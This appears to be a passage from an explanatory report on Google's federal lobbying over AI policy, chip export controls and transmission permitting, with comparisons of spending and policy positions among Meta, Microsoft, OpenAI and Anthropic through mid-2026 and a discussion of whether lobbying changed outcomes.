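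*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, described significant opposition in the technology industry to all three bills but did not name Google. China also objects, and its embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Why the Commerce Department is missing

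Google's in-house lobbying reports for the third quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025 both list "export administration and licensing" under the trade code. Neither lists contact with any federal agency, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules.

Google may still have spoken to Commerce. A technical discussion with a career licensing officer would not count as a lobbying contact, and neither would the written analysis that Google planned for May 2025. Google would also not have to report a meeting between Commerce and an executive who is not a registered lobbyist, because the form covers only the bodies that the lobbyists contacted.

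Google may also have lobbied the Commerce Department through outside firms. Any meetings their lobbyists held there would appear in the firms' reports, not Google's, so tracing Google's influence on export rules would require checking those reports client by client, including the ones for Google's cloud units.

### Power lines

In its 2025 response, Google linked its two requests, arguing that export controls work best alongside more domestic energy and infrastructure. It called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term.

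The October 2024 report has three energy entries: "Transmission development and deployment", "Sustainability efforts" and S. 4753, the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024. None mentions data centres, but the connection is easy to see. Google's data centres used about 30.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2024, 27% more than the year before and more than double the 2020 figure. That is an average of 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. Google does not publish how much of this electricity was for AI.

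A company can build a data centre in about two years, while a long power line can take more than ten. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took 17 years from proposal to construction. One reason is that a line crossing several states usually needs approval from each, and a state that gains little from the line has little reason to agree.

Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso wrote S. 4753 partly to fix this. Under the bill, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could have issued the permit for an important interstate line if a state had not approved it within a year. FERC already had a similar power, but only inside corridors that the Energy Department had designated, and the bill would have removed the need for that designation. It would also have made neighbouring grid regions plan lines together and charged the cost of new lines to the customers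 who benefit from them.

More transmission lines would give Google more places to build and better access to distant wind and solar farms. The company aims to run on carbon-free energy every hour of the day by 2030 on every grid where it operates, which is very difficult if the clean power is several states away.

The Senate energy committee approved the bill 15 to 4 in July 2024, but it never reached a floor vote and lapsed that winter.

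### The SPEED Act and a permitting firm

A year later, Google's energy list had grown from three entries to eight. The additions include two geothermal bills and two on getting more power through the grid. Another entry, "H.R. 3838 - SPEED Act", appears to be a mistake. The House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255* shows that H.R. 3838 was a defence bill whose title also abbreviates to SPEED. The permitting bill known as the SPEED Act is H.R. 4776.

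Google supported the SPEED Act, a permitting bill, according to *Google hires firm to lobby on permitting* (Cama, 2025). The bill would limit reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It would also give opponents less time to sue. Unlike S. 4753, it does little about who approves or pays for interstate transmission lines, so it would give Google only part of what it wanted.

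The House passed the bill in December 2025, mainly with Republican votes. The same week, the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid disclosed that Google had hired it to work on permitting reform. The firm's team included David Peluso, a former chief of staff to the Republican who had chaired the House energy committee.

Cama (2026) found in *Who is lobbying Congress on permitting reform?* that more than 200 organisations, including oil companies, utilities and environmental groups, reported lobbying on permitting in that quarter. By late January 2026, attention had moved to talks in the Senate.

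### Bills, emissions and neighbours

The most common objection to data-centre growth is that other customers pay for it. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states, holds auctions to ensure enough power plants will be available. Its July 2024 auction cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to data centres across the whole industry, not just Google's.

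Google argues that large electricity users should pay for what they need and be flexible about when they use it. In Nevada it agreed to pay a special rate that covers the cost of new geothermal power. In 2025 it signed agreements with two utilities to reduce its AI workloads when electricity demand peaks. These deals help, but a special rate for one power plant doesn't protect households from higher prices across a regional market. Flexibility probably helps more, because peak demand determines how much capacity a grid needs.

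Hundreds of environmental groups opposed S. 4753, which paired its power-line provisions with more oil and gas leasing and faster decisions on gas exports. Google reported that emissions from its data centres' energy use fell by 12% in 2024 even as their electricity use grew. That calculation gives Google credit for the clean power it buys under contract, but the local grid may still burn more gas when a data centre opens.

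Neighbours also worry about water, noise and land. Google has promised to replenish more fresh water than it consumes by 2030, but this helps a town only if the replenishment projects are in that town's watershed. Federal permitting reform would not settle most of these disputes, because data centres on private land mainly need local zoning approval. In September 2025, Google withdrew plans for a large data centre in Indianapolis shortly before a council vote, after months of opposition from residents.

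## How Google's spending and positions compared with other AI developers

In 2024, Google reported spending half as much on federal lobbying as Meta and about seven times as much as OpenAI. The table compares the companies' own reported totals.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 total relative to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3m | $24.2m | 2.0 times |
| Amazon | $17.8m | $17.6m | 1.5 times |
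| Google | $12.0m | $12.1m | – |
| Microsoft | $9.0m | $9.5m | 0.8 times |
| OpenAI | $0.26m | $1.76m | about a seventh |
| Anthropic | $0.28m | $0.72m | about a seventeenth |

Axios compiled the figures for the four largest companies from their federal filings. The other two rows come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), which uses data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. Axios lists $1.7 million for OpenAI and doesn't include Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's four quarterly reports for 2024, which LegiList reproduces, do add up to $720,000.

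Growth in Anthropic's lobbying spending is harder to interpret than growth in OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024, so the company's 2023 figure must come from outside firms' reports.

Minkin ranks Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft in the same order. Her count shows Microsoft's spending falling by about 2% in 2024, while Axios' count shows it rising by about 6%. We can therefore infer little from small yearly changes at a large company.

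### How much of each total concerned AI

The large companies also lobby on antitrust, tax, privacy and child safety. Axios found that in the third quarter of 2024, tech companies also lobbied on radio spectrum and affordable internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic have few interests outside AI, so most of their lobbying spending relates to it.

Google's lead over OpenAI and Anthropic is much smaller in AI lobbying than in total lobbying. Crude estimates of Google's AI lobbying for that quarter range from $500,000 to $1.26 million. OpenAI spent $430,000 in the same quarter and Anthropic spent $220,000, according to Axios (2024). By these estimates, Google spent roughly 1.2 to 3 times as much as OpenAI on AI lobbying, compared with seven times as much on lobbying overall.

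The smaller companies' reports are less useful on specific bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four AI bills from filings made on OpenAI's behalf by mid-2024. Two, the CREATE AI Act and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, were also on Google's list. The third, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, would have imposed transparency and certification duties on makers of higher-risk systems. The fourth, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, would have required federal agencies to follow NIST's guidance on AI risk. One of OpenAI's lobbyists had been a senior adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act.

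Anthropic describes its lobbying in broader terms. One report it has filed since registering lists AI reliability, infrastructure and national security in an entry under the computer industry code. OpenAI's descriptions have since become broader too. Its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is five printed pages long, compared with 24 for Amazon's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the same quarter. OpenAI's computer industry entry lists four subjects, including AI and copyright, without naming a bill.

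Microsoft publicly backed the CREATE AI Act in 2024 and OpenAI publicly backed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*.

### Positions in March 2025

The White House consultation on its AI Action Plan offers the best comparison, because every company answered the same question at about the same time. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official record, contains 10,068 responses. OpenAI's response came from its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), and Anthropic (2025) submitted its own a week before Google.

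The table relies on press summaries for Meta and Microsoft: PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Axios's *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* and Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025). "None reported" therefore does not prove that a company had no view. Like Google, the other companies were writing to suit a new administration.

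| Issue | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary, led by Commerce and NIST | Voluntary, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute | Keep the institute; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | No restrictions on open models | Support for NIST |
| State AI laws | Preempt those affecting frontier models | Preempt frontier security rules for companies that join the federal scheme | None reported | Warned that differing state rules harm innovation | None reported |
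| Training on copyrighted work | Fair use and data-mining exceptions | Fair use; resist foreign opt-out rules | None reported | Executive order declaring training on public data fair use | More access to government and publicly funded data |
| Chip exports | "Balanced" controls; criticised the diffusion rule | Keep the rule's three tiers but widen the top one | Stricter controls | None reported | Widen the top tier; enforce data-centre security |
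| Energy | Faster permitting, more transmission | The same, plus special zones for AI infrastructure | The same, plus a target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 | None reported | Faster permitting, stronger grid |
| Source | Google | Lehane | Anthropic | PYMNTS | Axios, PYMNTS, Meyer |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for national-security risks. Only Anthropic said developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks. It said the government first needed the staff and classified computers to gather such evidence. It also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become more capable of helping with parts of biological weapons development. Google did not ask the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which had already undergone deep staff cuts. In comments to NIST during the Biden administration,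 Microsoft had supported the institute's industry consortium.

Google and OpenAI both wanted federal law to displace state rules on frontier models, but OpenAI, unlike Google, tied that protection to participation in a voluntary federal testing scheme. Participating companies would be shielded from state rules on frontier model security and would also receive threat intelligence and an easier path to government contracts. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told a reporter that the incentive to take part was that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

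According to a footnote in Lehane's submission, preemption would take an act of Congress, so Meyer's statement that OpenAI did not want federal legislation can't be quite right. Still, OpenAI's position had changed since May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for a federal agency to license powerful models.

Just Security lists preemption among the themes on which the submissions converged. Anthropic is the exception among these developers, as Meyer's comparison attributes no request for preemption to it. A company that thinks mandatory testing may become necessary has less reason to want state rules removed before a federal one exists, although Anthropic did not give that explanation.

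On copyright, OpenAI made Google's argument in stronger language. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Even if true, that would not show whether training harms the market for the original works, which a court has to consider. Lehane asserted, as Google did, that training causes little such harm, but neither offered evidence. Google praised text-and-data-mining exceptions in general, while OpenAI objected that the EU's version lets rightsholders opt out.

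Meta made the boldest request, asking for an executive order. Such an order could set federal agencies' position, but it would not bind a judge in a copyright case. Authors were already suing Anthropic, so it had as much at stake as any of the other companies, but the published comparisons list no copyright request from it.

The companies disagreed most about chip exports. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. It also wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's structure and move more countries into its top tier, while Google disliked the rule as a whole.

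Microsoft has a cloud business like Google's, but it wanted more money to enforce the part of the rule that required secure, government-approved data centres. It said this would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through small, careless providers in Asia and the Middle East. Enforcement would also have steered customers towards large providers that could afford the approval process, including Google, so Google's hostility to the rule is a little surprising. Anthropic had less to lose from its position because it rented its computing power and had no overseas data-centre business.

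Although Google was a major investor in Anthropic, the two companies took opposite positions on how strict chip export controls should be.

The developers disagreed least about energy. Anthropic set a target of 50 gigawatts, about 14 times the average power use of all Google's data centres in 2024, while Google set no target. OpenAI proposed exempting some AI projects from environmental review and passing a "National Transmission Highway Act" modelled on the 1956 law that funded the interstate highways.

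Meta differed from the other developers mainly on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A licensing law like the ENFORCE Act could have been a serious problem for Meta, which gave its best models away. In its March 2024 comments to the Commerce Department, Meta (2024) argued that open models let developers build things they could not otherwise afford, and said federal agencies were already using its Llama 2 model. OpenAI said the country needed both open and closed models. Google also releases open models but did not emphasize them in its response.

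### What had changed by 2026

The companies' later statements mostly extended what they said in March 2025. After the White House published its plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's sections on energy and safety testing, but called for strict export controls and added a request for transparency standards for AI developers. In October, OpenAI (2025) praised an Energy Department move to streamline state-by-state approvals for energy infrastructure.

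The larger change was in what the companies needed from Washington. By early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would allow, and it listed "acceptable use policy" and defence procurement among its lobbying subjects. Axios reported that in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline while it negotiated. The year before, Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. The government also delayed OpenAI's newest model. It was no longer treating frontier developers in line with the voluntary arrangements that Google and OpenAI had proposed in 2025.

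### Lobbying as education

*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a September 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that AI companies' lobbyists spent much of their time explaining the technology to lawmakers with slides and briefing papers, often without asking for a vote either way. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group that includes Microsoft and OpenAI, called this educational work "the primary thing that we do". The lobbyists also argued that fears about AI were overblown and that America should not copy the European Union's AI Act.

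The industry argues that it has expertise Congress needs. Companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a congressional aide who has to understand one quickly will learn more from an engineer who worked on it than from most professors. The industry's critics can also teach congressional staff. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the Associated Press that this kind of teaching builds trust because it comes without a request.

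Academics have less to spend on lobbying. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared his position to explaining something to a neighbour in the front row of a heavy metal concert. His colleague Asu Ozdaglar said academics were keeping up but lacked computing power. MIT had held its own briefings for lawmakers, but academics thought members of Congress listened more readily to well-known companies than to impartial experts.

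The concern is reasonable, because nobody outside the room can check a private briefing for what it leaves out.

Microsoft's support for the CREATE AI Act, which would have eased Ozdaglar's problem, complicates any picture of companies trying to keep universities weak.

### Rivals' spending since 2024

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $12.1m | $13.1m | $6.4m |
| Anthropic | $0.72m | $3.1m | $3.5m |
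| OpenAI | $1.76m | nearly $3m | $2.2m |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It reported $1.56 million for the first quarter and $1.97 million for the second, while OpenAI reported about $1 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both spent less than the largest technology companies, including Meta, which spent about $13.1 million in those six months.

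Google outspent Anthropic on lobbying by 17 to 1 in 2024, but the ratio has since fallen to less than 2 to 1. Crude estimates suggest that AI made up between 17% and 42% of Google's lobbying in 2024. If that range still held in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more on AI lobbying than Google by then. However, Google has added many AI bills to the list it lobbies on since 2024, so AI's share of its lobbying may well be higher.

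Lobbying totals also exclude political donations, which include some of the largest sums. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### Whether the spending changed outcomes

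The Kids Online Safety Act would have required online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect children from certain harms. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it died in the House. Alix Fraser of Issue One told Minkin that the reason was "simple: money". Her analysis shows that six technology companies spent $61.5 million on lobbying that year and employed nearly 300 lobbyists.

Those numbers don't establish the claim. The $61.5 million covers every subject the companies lobbied on, and about $12 million of it came from three of the six, Microsoft, Snap and X, which had endorsed the bill. The six companies were also lobbying the Senate, where the bill passed easily. House Republican leaders also said they worried about free speech, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the bill.

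Spending may still have influenced the outcome. A company that expects to lose a Senate vote can concentrate on the few House leaders who decide which bills reach the floor. To show that this happened, Issue One would need to know whom the lobbyists met after the Senate vote and what they asked for. It would also need evidence that those leaders changed course, and some reason to think they wouldn't have done so without the lobbying. LD-2 reports can't supply any of this. Emails or draft amendments would help far more than spending totals.

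It is also hard to show that lobbying determined what happened to AI bills. Some lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the lack of AI legislation showed the industry's campaign had worked. But most bills fail anyway, and those that companies supported in 2024 lapsed along with the ones they probably opposed. In 2025, the Senate also removed the ban on state AI rules, which was close to what Google and OpenAI had requested.

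The executive branch has given Google more of what it wanted. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws and to rely on existing regulators, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). Google had asked for both a year earlier, but the administration was already inclined that way.

On copyright, the same framework left fair use to the courts and suggested that Congress consider more protection for intellectual property. This gave Google, OpenAI and Meta less than they had sought. Record companies lobbied on the other side, and their trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The association's chairman told Bloomberg Government that the administration's views had evolved between May and December.

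Companies may also spend more on lobbying because they are in trouble, so comparing spending with results can make lobbying look harmful. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, raised its lobbying spending from $2.8 million in 2022 to $8.7 million in 2023, and Congress still passed a law in April 2024 requiring it to sell the app or face a ban. Anthropic's record quarter for lobbying spending in 2026 coincided with the export controls on its models.

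Nvidia is the case that most suggests lobbying spending influenced policy. The company increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and President Trump eased the limits on its chip sales to China in July and December 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met the president several times that year, and those meetings may have influenced him more than the lobbyists did. A year later, though, Congress was considering the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales.
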